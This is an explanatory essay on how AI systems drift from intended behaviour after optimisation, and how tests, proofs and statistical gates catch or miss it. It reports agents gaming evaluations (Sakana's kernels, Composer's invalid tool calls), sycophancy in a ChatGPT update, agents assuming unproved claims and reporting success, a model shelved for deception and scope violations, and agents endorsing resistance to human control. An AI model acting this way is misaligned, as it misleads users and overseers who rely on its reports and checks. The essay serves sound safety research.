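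When the instructions only stated that the goal was profit, final drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When agents were emphatically told that profit was the only goal, drift almost disappeared. But emphatic instructions did not always prevent drift in a harder test, in which agents pursued profits for a while as a step towards reducing emissions and then had to switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better and always made its new investments in line with the original goal, even after 64 steps. Yet its drift score had been above 0.9 with the simple profit instructions, so success in one test did not predict success in the other.

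To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues changed what the agents could see of the earlier steps. Replacing those steps with meaningless text of the same length mostly produced much less drift, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they deleted the conversation but kept the portfolio, drift no longer grew with the number of steps. In another test, they replaced the agents' past replies with nonsense, and drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. These results suggest that agents tend to continue the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, though many of the comparisons were not statistically significant.

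*Inherited Goal Drift* repeated the test with newer models. Under pressure alone, they showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then gave them the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and asked them to continue it. Several then drifted too, and GPT-5.1 was the only model that resisted consistently across the tests. Many of the others recognised the right goal and bought suitable stocks, but failed to sell the unsuitable ones they already held. In the pressure test, all the models continued from the same GPT-4o mini run, so their ranking might have been different with another run. Even so, replacing an agent's model may not stop the drift if the new model continues from the old one's history.

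Drift can also lead towards safer behaviour. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule and 12 tasks in random order, while comments in the code gave reasons to break the rule. In one experiment, the rule told GPT-5 mini to save time by skipping a security check. By the ninth task, the agent was breaking the rule in every run. When the rule required the check and the comments favoured speed, the agent rarely broke it. A designer who cared about security might have preferred the first result, even though the agent departed from its specification. An attacker who can edit the comments could exploit this tendency, for instance by inventing a security concern to stop the agent from following a legitimate instruction.

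### Lost safety training, bad habits and new goals

These studies describe failures that need different remedies. If changes to the weights have damaged a model's safety training, clearing its memory won't help, and developers must retrain it or return to an earlier version. Self-training and the harmless fine-tuning that Qi and colleagues studied can both cause this damage. Das and colleagues also cite work in which harmless fine-tuning for helpfulness led models to mishandle private information.

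In other cases the safety training is intact, but the agent applies a habit where it doesn't belong. The customer service agent's refunds and most of the failures in *SEABench* are examples. Removing the memory should restore the old behaviour. Shao and colleagues gave seven models records of past successes that encouraged bad shortcuts, and several acted against the interests of users or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without those records, none of them did. Developers can therefore test for this kind of failure by running the agent with and without what it has learned.

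An agent that has adopted a different goal would be more worrying, because it might look for new ways to pursue that goal when its usual methods fail, or try to avoid correction. None of these experiments clearly shows an agent adopting a different goal. Some of the trading agents stated a changed goal when asked, but they had just read a long record of themselves acting on it. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "goal drift" for something much milder, where an agent becomes absorbed in a subtask, such as continuing to search after it has found the answer.

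The lack of clear examples doesn't rule out dangerous changes after a safety test. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that an AI with largely benign motives can develop dangerous ones during use. It describes this as the most plausible way for AIs to become consistently hostile to their developers in the near future. If so, even an accurate assessment before release would not be enough.

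### Must closed societies of agents become unsafe?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that a society of AI agents cannot keep improving itself, remain isolated from people and stay safe all at once. They say in the title that safety is "always vanishing" in such societies, but their mathematics doesn't establish this.

They represent safety by an ideal distribution of outputs π*, and the agents' state after t rounds by Θₜ. In an isolated society, each state depends only on the one before. A standard theorem then says that the agents cannot gain information about π*:

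$$I(\pi^*;\Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi^*;\Theta_t).$$

But the inequality allows the information to stay the same for ever, as it would if the agents kept an exact copy of their original safety rules. It also does not show whether the agents act on the information they have.

A second theorem explains how safety could decline. In each round, the agents learn from N of their own outputs. Training does nothing to preserve safe outputs that seldom appear among the N, so they may become rarer still. The theorem assumes that some safe outputs are already this rare, and that outputs missing from the training data tend to become rarer. A corollary describes the decline as the "typical" outcome, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title.

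Measuring safety by the KL divergence from π* can also make a harmless system look much less safe than a dangerous one. Suppose π* gives two safe answers equally often. A system that gives the first answer 99% of the time and the second 1% of the time has a divergence of about 1.61. A system that gives each safe answer 40% of the time and a dangerous answer 20% of the time has a divergence of about 0.22. Wang and colleagues count the first system's narrower range of safe behaviour as a loss of safety. Their theorem allows this narrowing as an alternative to harmful behaviour, so it can't show that a closed society must become dangerous.

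Their experiments use two kinds of self-evolving system built on a small model, Qwen3-8B. Over 20 rounds, both became easier to trick into giving harmful answers and less accurate on a test of truthfulness. In one system, the average harmfulness of answers to these attacks rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale of 1 to 5. This is consistent with the declines Shao and colleagues measured, but harmfulness was already high at the start, and the experiments cover only one model.

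Wang and colleagues also describe conversations on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents invented a religion and endorsed calls to resist human control. They selected these examples and do not report how often agents objected. In one example, an agent posted what looked like a secret access key, and others sensibly advised replacing it. Moltbook is a poor example of an isolated society if people can influence what the agents post.

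Wang and colleagues suggest adding an outside verifier, resetting agents to an earlier safe version, bringing in outside data or deleting unsafe memories, but they didn't test these remedies. One version of the verifier uses fixed rules written in advance, so even by their own account the agents might not need constant human supervision. A more defensible conclusion is that safety isn't guaranteed to last when agents learn only from one another, so developers need some way to preserve it.

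## Cases from systems in use

Those experiments were run to find failures. In the cases below, companies were trying to improve systems they had released or were about to release, and outsiders sometimes noticed the fault first.

### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a faulty update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model passed the company's review. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

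OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. Automated tests then measure the model's abilities and personality, and in-house experts talk to it. Safety tests can block a release, but in 2025 these mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Finally, an A/B test compares the new model with the current one by giving it to a small number of users.

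OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes, one of which added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some made-up numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 2 points below a frank one on the primary signal and 3 points above it on user ratings. If all the weight starts on the primary signal and one change moves 15% of it to user ratings, the flattering answer is still 1.25 points behind overall. A second change of the same size leaves it 0.5 points behind. A third puts it 0.25 points ahead, and training starts to favour flattery. Testing each change separately would not have revealed the problem.

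The automated tests looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No release test measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's specification for its models explicitly discourages it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the update.

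The user trial was a weaker check than it seemed, because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which training had just rewarded the model for improving. An answer that pleases people but serves them badly would score well in both training and the trial. Campbell described the same problem with achievement tests.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when trial results look good.

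Nobody had formally checked the earlier versions for sycophancy, so this case is closest to optimisation changing behaviour that the check never covered.

The exact cause of the sycophancy is less certain. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account, published a few days later, attributes it to several changes and calls this an early assessment. OpenAI does not report retraining the model without the user ratings, a test that would have shown how much they contributed.

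### Faster GPU code that avoided its test

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system very similar to the tuner in the sorting example. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how it writes kernels, small programs that do the heavy arithmetic of AI on graphics processors (GPUs). Language models first translate an operation from PyTorch, a machine learning library, into a kernel. An evaluation program then compares the kernel's output with PyTorch's as the correctness gate and measures its speed, the proxy objective. The system shows the models up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and asks for new ones.

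Lange and colleagues reported that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of 250 benchmark tasks. The median speedup on those tasks was 1.52 times, with a few of 50 times or more. In publicity quoted by the newsletter Import AI (2025), the company mentioned speedups as high as 10 to 100 times.

A Twitter user called main_horse then tested some of the kernels and discovered that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana had applied this check to every candidate. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists a similar trick, in which a kernel does nothing and the evaluation code reads an answer from reused memory.

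Sakana acknowledged the problem, credited the tester and made its evaluation code more robust. In a public statement quoted in an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company said the exploit had worked "in a number of cases". Lange and colleagues wrote "in a small percentage of cases" in their corrected paper, and neither source gives a count.

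Fixing this loophole did not settle how much of the speedup was real, because the benchmark had other faults. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an average speedup of 3.13 times for a later version of the system on 200 of the tasks. Excluding the faulty tasks reduced the average to 1.49 times.

One of the faulty tasks was to multiply by a diagonal matrix, which is zero except along its diagonal. This only requires scaling each row by a single number, but the benchmark's PyTorch version didn't use this shortcut, so a kernel that did was 51 times as fast. Another task ended by converting a list of numbers into proportions that sum to 1. The list had only one number, so the result was always 1, and a kernel written to always return 1 was 124 times as fast.

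Lange and colleagues call both of these "cheating" kernels, but both kernels give the right answers to the tasks as written. The benchmark was badly specified from the start, so this isn't drift, although it inflated the results much as drift would. A single speedup of 124 times raises the average speedup across 200 tasks by about 0.6.

Six days before the date on Sakana's first paper, the evaluation organisation METR published *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), a study of the same kind of work, for which it had removed flawed tasks from the benchmark. Sakana's researchers knew of this but kept all the tasks so that they could compare their results with earlier ones. They say they checked their best kernels for accuracy and signs of exploitation.

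*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) later reported an independent review of the kernels Sakana had published for 59 of the tasks. For each task, a language model reviewed the fastest kernel marked as correct, and moved on to the next fastest if that kernel gamed the evaluation or merely called PyTorch functions. It reviewed 450 kernels and found an acceptable one for 52 tasks, with a geometric mean speedup of 1.13 times. The review used Sakana's timings and did not run the kernels, so it is not a full replication. Still, it supports the conclusion that the system made real but modest improvements.

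The same paper reports that once one of the researchers' own kernel-writing agents had gamed the evaluation, its later attempts tended to reuse the trick. In one set-up with GPT-5.2, the average speedup was 2.85 times with gamed kernels removed and 5.34 times with them included. Instructions not to game the evaluation did not reliably prevent gaming. In one set-up with a smaller model, gamed attempts rose from 50 to 95 after the researchers added these instructions.

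### A coding model retrained every few hours

By early 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, was training its Composer model on users' responses to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could release a new version as often as every five hours. Each version first had to pass tests for significant regressions. In user trials, this training made people more likely to keep Composer's edits and less likely to send a dissatisfied reply.

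Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards without helping users. It reads files and runs commands by issuing instructions called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, and Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. This probably happened because training made ordinary failures less common but never penalised invalid calls, so their share grew. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

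The other problem was harder to recognise. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Suppose a good edit earns 1 point, a bad edit loses 1 point and a question earns nothing. An edit with a 40% chance of being good is worth −0.2 points on average, so asking a question scores higher.

Users sometimes need the model to ask a question, but Cursor's reward never penalised asking too many, and the rate of editing would have dropped steeply without a correction. The company caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. The share of edits that users keep might not have revealed the problem, because that share can rise when a model attempts only the safest edits.

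Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users complain when a model fails them, so each attempt serves as a bug report. This is plausible for failures that annoy people, such as broken tool calls, but less reassuring for flattery, since the users who tried OpenAI's update seemed to like it.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

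OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the cause of a relatively harmless fault, its models' increasing use of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%. Staff noticed the rise while investigating complaints that the model was overfamiliar, but did not find it alarming. No sudden fall in a test score helped them find the cause. By the release of GPT-5.4, staff and users could see that the habit had grown.

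ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose at the time, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained this personality using a reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problems. The reward was a proxy for playfulness, and mentioning goblins was an easy way to get a higher score.

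The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model had its Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which the models' own answers, including some that mentioned goblins, became examples for further training.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered those words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. This model never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions. Removing a faulty reward may therefore not be enough if later models learn from answers that it shaped.

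The evidence that the reward favoured goblins is fairly strong, because OpenAI compared answers to the same problems, but the evidence for how the habit spread is weaker. Mentions with and without the Nerdy instructions could have risen together for some other reason, and OpenAI does not report training a comparison model without the Nerdy reward. OpenAI was also lucky that the habit involved a few unusual words, which are easy to count, because a slight tendency to agree too readily would be much harder to find.

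### What companies choose to publish

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But it did worse on two tests, which covered staying within its authorised scope and reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

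Optimisation could have improved one ability at the expense of intended behaviour, but none of these reports identifies the cause, and a change in the training data might explain the results equally well. New versions are also not always worse. OpenAI had described the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, as better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-6.1 Astra is unusual because the public heard about a model that failed its checks before release. Companies choose which failures to describe and in how much detail, and they face more pressure to explain the ones outsiders have noticed. Sakana corrected its paper after an outsider tested its kernels. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes a public post about the instruction against goblins, made the day before OpenAI published its explanation. Cursor described its two problems after fixing both,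 in an article promoting its training method. Published cases are therefore likely to leave out failures that nobody outside noticed or that the company has not solved.

These cases are still good evidence that systems can get worse in ways their developers' checks miss, and they show in some detail how this happens. They can't show how common it is, because we don't know how many other updates went well or failed unnoticed.

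Estimating a rate requires examining a whole set of systems or tests, including those with no known problem. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for AI agents and found 323 (16%) that leading models could hack when given only the task description. This figure is the share of tasks that were vulnerable and doesn't measure how often models exploit such weaknesses in products.

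## Formally verified software and what its proofs leave out

The companies in those cases relied on tests and user trials, which only sample a system's behaviour. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, by Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, calculates that if a program fails on one input in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 random tests will find nothing wrong. A mathematical proof can cover every input, which makes it attractive as a check that a system must pass while it is being optimised. But proofs also have gaps, which an optimiser can exploit.

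### What a machine-checked proof establishes

To verify a program P formally, engineers write its specification as a formula S and their assumptions about the input as a formula A. They then prove

$$\forall x:\; A(x) \Rightarrow S(x, P(x)),$$

which means that for every input x satisfying A, the output P(x) satisfies S. A proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq checks each step against fixed rules of logic, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

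For the sorting routine, A might limit customer numbers to two billion, and S would contain the two written clauses. The version that compares only 16 bits misplaces some orders, so it can't have a valid proof, but the version that jumbles one customer's orders can, because S doesn't specify their sequence.

The proof also depends on things outside the formula, including the compiler, the hardware, the proof checker and the runtime (the supporting code that handles memory and files). The mathematical description of the program has to be accurate too. Amrollahi and colleagues give the example of Java's binary search, which for nearly a decade added two list positions without allowing for a sum too large for the computer's integers. Tests missed the bug because their lists were too short, and a proof that treated the positions as unlimited integers would also have missed it.

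### 105 million attempts to break lean-zip

A team of ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used zlib compression software, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems states that if any data smaller than a gigabyte is compressed, at any compression level, decompressing it returns the original.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip, a formally verified program. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not know the code was verified, then had the agent attack it. The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on many altered inputs and checking for crashes. In about 105.8 million runs, it found no memory faults in the verified code but found two faults elsewhere.

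One fault was in the Lean runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime adds 24 to n and reserves that much memory. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves a tiny block, and the program can write far past the end of that block. Every version of Lean up to that time had this fault.

The other bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which no theorem covered. The code used the size given in the file's header without checking it, so a 156-byte file could crash the program if its header gave a size of several exabytes.

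The clean result for the verified code is impressive, but the proofs only partly explain it. Lean's type system prevents many memory faults even in unverified programs. Running the same attack on an unverified Lean program would help separate the effect of the proofs from that of the type system. Fuzzing for crashes is also a weak test of whether the decompressed data are correct.

In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, using a tool called Csmith. They found no bugs in its verified optimisation stages but some in its unverified front end.

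Proof checkers can have faults too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a soundness bug in Lean, the kind of bug that could make a checker accept a false theorem. Amrollahi and colleagues describe such bugs as rare in decades of use. The specification is a much more likely source of error.

### Proved code that computed the wrong keys

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI coding agents write security software in SPARK, a programming language designed for verification. Philipp directed the agents and reviewed their work but wrote none of their code or proofs. A tool called GNATprove breaks each program into small claims and tries to prove them. It eventually proved all 49,280, but the software had serious defects.

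One error was in the agent's implementation of SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. Both computers derive their encryption keys by hashing several values in a fixed order, and the agent's code swapped two of them. Every proof succeeded, and so did the opening handshake, which doesn't depend on that order. But the first encrypted message failed when the code was run against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. Running two copies of the agent's code against each other would not have revealed the error, because both would have made the same swap.

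The other defect was in FrodoKEM, an encryption method designed to withstand quantum computers. The agent's code packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the method's smallest setting. The code passed the official tests for that setting, but the tests for larger settings exposed the mistake.

Philipp calls the FrodoKEM case a correct proof of a wrong specification, but "missing specification" might be more accurate. For both of these modules, GNATprove had established only that the code was free of run-time errors such as overflow. Nobody had used it to prove that the results were right. It did prove this for some simpler components, such as the AES cipher, and Philipp reports no wrong results there.

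A proof that a program's results are correct doesn't cover how long the program takes to run. If the time depends on a secret key, an attacker may be able to work out the key by timing the program. These defects were present from the start, so they are not drift, but speed tuning could easily introduce a timing leak later. For example, an optimiser that skips unnecessary work for some keys would make the running time depend on the key, while leaving every output unchanged and every proof valid.

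### A payment system checked again after its repair

*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) reports an audit of the payment software at Dubray's own restaurant. The software has to keep the till, the card terminal and the payment company's records in agreement. The audit used model checking rather than a proof about the code itself. Claude agents wrote a simplified model of the system, and the model checker TLC explored every state the model could reach.

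The main payment paths were correct, but the audit found seven gaps in how the software handled failures. In the worst one, a staff member cancels a payment while the request is still on its way to the payment company. The customer can still tap a card, and the payment company then charges them for an order that the till has recorded as cancelled.

The agents wrote a patch and checked the model again with five kinds of failure enabled at once. The original violations were all gone, but a bookkeeping rule still failed. If the bank approved only part of the amount, a recovery routine could record the payment before the new safeguard rejected it. The software would then both mark the order as paid and flag the charge for a refund.

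A second patch fixed this. While checking it, the agents found that a routine added by the first patch could record a partial payment that the safeguard had already rejected, so they fixed that too.

The repair itself created the problem with the added routine, so that problem is a better argument for repeating a check after every change than the bookkeeping defect, which was left over from an old fault. Repeating the check was also quick, since the original models had at most about 100 states each and TLC explored them in under a second.

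The model did not reveal every mistake, though. Dubray's tests ran against an emulator of the payment company's service, and the emulator and the code shared a wrong assumption about what the service returns for a duplicate request. A single experiment with the company's real test service exposed the mistake and showed that a whole recovery procedure could never run. Dubray acknowledges that shared mistakes were more likely because the same family of AI models had written the software, the model and the patch.

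Engineers can reduce this risk by comparing records of the running system with the specification. *HoldSpec* (2026) describes how Howard and colleagues built such a comparison into the routine automated checks on the Confidential Consortium Framework and found six bugs.

### Keeping a proof valid while the code changes

Suppose the sorting routine decides which of two customer numbers comes first by testing whether a < b. The tuner proposes to compute a - b instead and test whether the result is negative. The subtraction uses 32-bit arithmetic, which can hold numbers up to about 2.147 billion and wraps around to negative values beyond that.

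Translation validation, which Amir Pnueli and colleagues introduced for compilers in 1998, checks each optimised program against the program it came from. It doesn't require a proof that the optimiser always works. Here, the validator asks an automatic solver for two allowed numbers on which the versions disagree:

$$0 \le a,b \le 2\times 10^9 \quad\text{and}\quad (a<b) \neq (a\ominus b<0),$$

where ⊖ is 32-bit subtraction. No such pair exists, because the difference is never more than two billion and so never wraps around. The validator accepts the change. For the version that compares only 16 bits, the solver would find a = 65,536 and b = 1. The last 16 bits of 65,536 are all zero, so that version puts it before 1, and the validator rejects it.

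If the checked version meets the specification and the new version always gives the same output, the new version also meets the specification, and nobody has to redo the original proof. This equivalence also preserves requirements that nobody wrote down, as long as they concern the output.

| Change to the sorting routine | Same output as the checked version? | Meets the written specification? |
|---|---|---|
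| Subtracts instead of comparing | Yes | Yes |
| Mixes up one customer's orders | No | Yes |
| Compares only 16 bits | No | No |

Requiring equivalence to the checked version would therefore have stopped both of the tuner's harmful changes, while the written specification stops only one. But it also preserves old bugs and rules out harmless changes to the output. Equivalence also holds only for the inputs covered by the assumption. If the company later gives test accounts negative numbers, the routine may have to compare 2 billion with −1 billion. The difference of 3 billion wraps around to about −1.29 billion, so the new version puts the larger number first, whereas the original comparison would have ordered them correctly.

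Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, requires the supplier of a program to prove that the program meets a safety policy set by the recipient, who then checks the proof. In the example, the tuner would submit its new comparison with a proof that the subtraction never wraps around. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so the gate can be small and the tuner doesn't have to be trusted. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that the same applies to AI-written proofs, because the checker will reject any nonsense a model hallucinates and make the model try again.

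When the output is supposed to change, engineers have to prove the new version against the specification again. Philipp notes that Amazon does this continuously for s2n, its library for encrypted connections. The protection this gives depends on what the specification includes. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed the tests. No one could have proved that this version's data would survive a restart, but it might still have been possible to prove that it answered queries correctly while running.

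### Programs that must prove their own improvements

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself but must find a proof before each change. The program starts with a problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the program's own code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function such as expected total future reward.

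The searcher looks for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it now gives higher utility than keeping the current program. Keeping the current program includes the chance of finding something better later, so the proof must also show that waiting isn't worthwhile. Once the machine finds such a proof, it switches to the new program, which may replace even the proof searcher.

A Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove with its axioms and computing time. Useful proofs are very hard to obtain for a neural network that learns from noisy data. The proof also covers only the stated utility function, so if that function is a proxy, proving that each change raises it doesn't protect against overoptimisation. In the earlier video-feed example, a Gödel machine whose utility function counted only revenue could prove that it should sacrifice well-being.

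*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test. The candidate and the current version attempt the same fresh tasks. One form of the test works like a series of bets on the candidate, starting with a stake of 1. If half the stake is bet each time, a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The test accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 1/α. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the chance that this ever happens is at most α.

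To limit errors over many attempts, the gate divides a total allowance δ among them. One schedule gives attempt k the share

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)},$$

and these shares add up to δ. With δ = 5%, the stake must reach 40 on the first attempt, which takes at least ten wins in a row. On the tenth attempt it must reach 2,200, which takes at least 19. The chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement stays below 5%, however many changes the system proposes. A gate that used the same 5% threshold every time would have no such limit, because an optimiser could keep submitting candidates until one passed by luck.

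Wu and colleagues tested the method on a small numerical problem, with 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. In 76.5% of the runs, a simple gate that accepted any candidate with a better score on eight tasks let through at least one change that was not an improvement. The statistical gate never did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the statistical gate needed about nine times as many comparisons. A plain 5% test on each candidate also made no errors and needed slightly fewer comparisons, so this experiment supports careful testing more than the shared allowance.

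The guarantee requires the evaluation code, the test data and the record of the allowance to stay out of the system's reach, which is a major departure from the original Gödel machine. Wu and colleagues also point out that the method can't repair a badly chosen objective.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) propose a less strict rule in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*. Their gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted updates that cause an unacceptable loss. They tested it on agents that rewrote their own prompts, tools and other supporting parts for question answering and programming. On average, 45.59% of accepted updates were inferior with a gate that accepted any update with a higher score, compared with 2.78% with TRUST.

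TRUST can also allow small losses that could add up. Suppose the gate allows any loss smaller than one percentage point. Forty updates that each lose 0.9 points would lose 36 points in total, and none would count as a false acceptance. This didn't happen in the experiments, where the largest declines averaged only 0.047 points. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on medical prediction models that called the same problem "bio-creep". Developers could guard against it by also comparing each candidate with the version they originally reviewed.

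### Shields that adjust to what they learn

A proof can also cover a shield instead of the policy it constrains. The policy can then keep learning without a new proof for every version, although it may come to depend on the shield. The usual problem is that the proof needs a model of the environment, and a cautious model makes the shield too restrictive. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, address this by leaving some quantities in the proof unspecified and estimating them while the system runs.

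One of their examples is a train that must stop before a point e. Its real acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the acceleration that the controller commands, and θ and φ are unknown. The shield keeps a lower bound θ̲ on θ and an upper bound φ̄ on φ. If the strongest braking command is B, the train can count on slowing at a rate of at least θ̲B − φ̄. At position x and speed v it is safe if

$$x + \frac{v^2}{2(\underline{\theta}B - \bar{\varphi})} \le e.$$

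Before allowing the train to accelerate, the shield checks that, at the end of the next control interval, the train could still stop in time.

If the train is moving at 20 metres per second and B is 1 metre per second squared, then with θ̲ = 0.7 and φ̄ = 0.1 the guaranteed braking rate is 0.6 metres per second squared and the train needs 333 metres to stop. If measurements improve the bounds to 0.9 and 0.05, the rate rises to 0.85 and the distance falls to 235 metres. The shield can then let the train go faster for longer. This requires no new proof, because engineers have already proved the rule for all valid bounds.

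The measurements are noisy, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. It also assumes that θ and φ are constant. If the brakes wear out, the true θ may fall below the bound that the shield learned when they were new. The bounds in this example only get tighter, so the shield would keep using the old bound. An engineer who expects wear would have to include it in the model.

### Changing the question to get a proof

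An agent that has to produce a proof can make the task easier by changing what it has to prove. In Philipp's project, an agent that couldn't prove some claims told GNATprove to assume them and reported success. Philipp noticed and banned this, but the agent later began excluding pieces of code from the proof. A complete ban on exclusions wasn't practical, because GNATprove can't analyse some code, such as the part that handles network connections.

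In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) describes using an agent to build a small logic solver. The agent changed specifications and assumed intermediate results instead of proving them. Once, rather than prove that a reorganised program was correct, it made a complete second copy of the program.

A specification can also be too weak without anyone tampering with it. Amrollahi and colleagues specified a filter that should pick out derangements, which are rearrangements of a list in which every item moves. Their specification requires everything the filter accepts to be a derangement, so, as they point out, a filter that rejects everything also satisfies it. The specification was enough to expose the bug they were studying, but it would fail as a check on speed tuning, because the fastest filter is one that rejects everything.

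Spiwack recommends keeping the important statements apart from the proofs, so that changes to the statements stand out. It would be safer still to keep them where the agent can't edit them, as proof-carrying code does with the recipient's policy. This would be stricter than the SCAFFOLD-CEGIS gate, which could lower a protection's priority if changes kept violating it. People would then have to spend time approving every real change to the requirements, but that is probably the right use of their time.

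### Whether cheap proofs change the balance

Formal verification used to take too much work for most software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. But CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Changes also took a lot of work, because a small edit to a program could break proofs in many places.

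AI has greatly reduced the human time that both jobs take. Philipp estimates that using the agents took 20 to 40 times less human time than comparable work by hand, but this estimate rests on one comparison with a junior developer, for a proof that covered only run-time errors. A presentation published by Lean (2026) describes how Ilya Sergey verified a safety checker for the programming language Move in 27 working days, with Claude handling the proof repairs and other routine parts. The work would have taken an estimated five to six months without AI.

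Verification projects have also grown in scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped notice for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the length of the proofs as 180 million lines. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents verified the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal. Both projects proved properties of the machine code, so their results don't depend on the compiler being correct, unlike Philipp's.

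Proofs still add to the time and computation needed to produce a program. Spiwack found that working with an agent was much faster than writing a program and its proof by hand, but not faster than writing the program without the proof. The model produced roughly 100 times as much output for the proofs as for the code. The project was small. An agent that can't find a proof may waste a lot of computing time on a correct version of the program.

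The saving that matters most for drift is probably in repairing proofs after the software changes. Companies may be running version 40 of a program when they have only reviewed version 1, partly because repeating the full check is too expensive. If an agent can update the proofs overnight, companies can require a valid proof for every version before running it.

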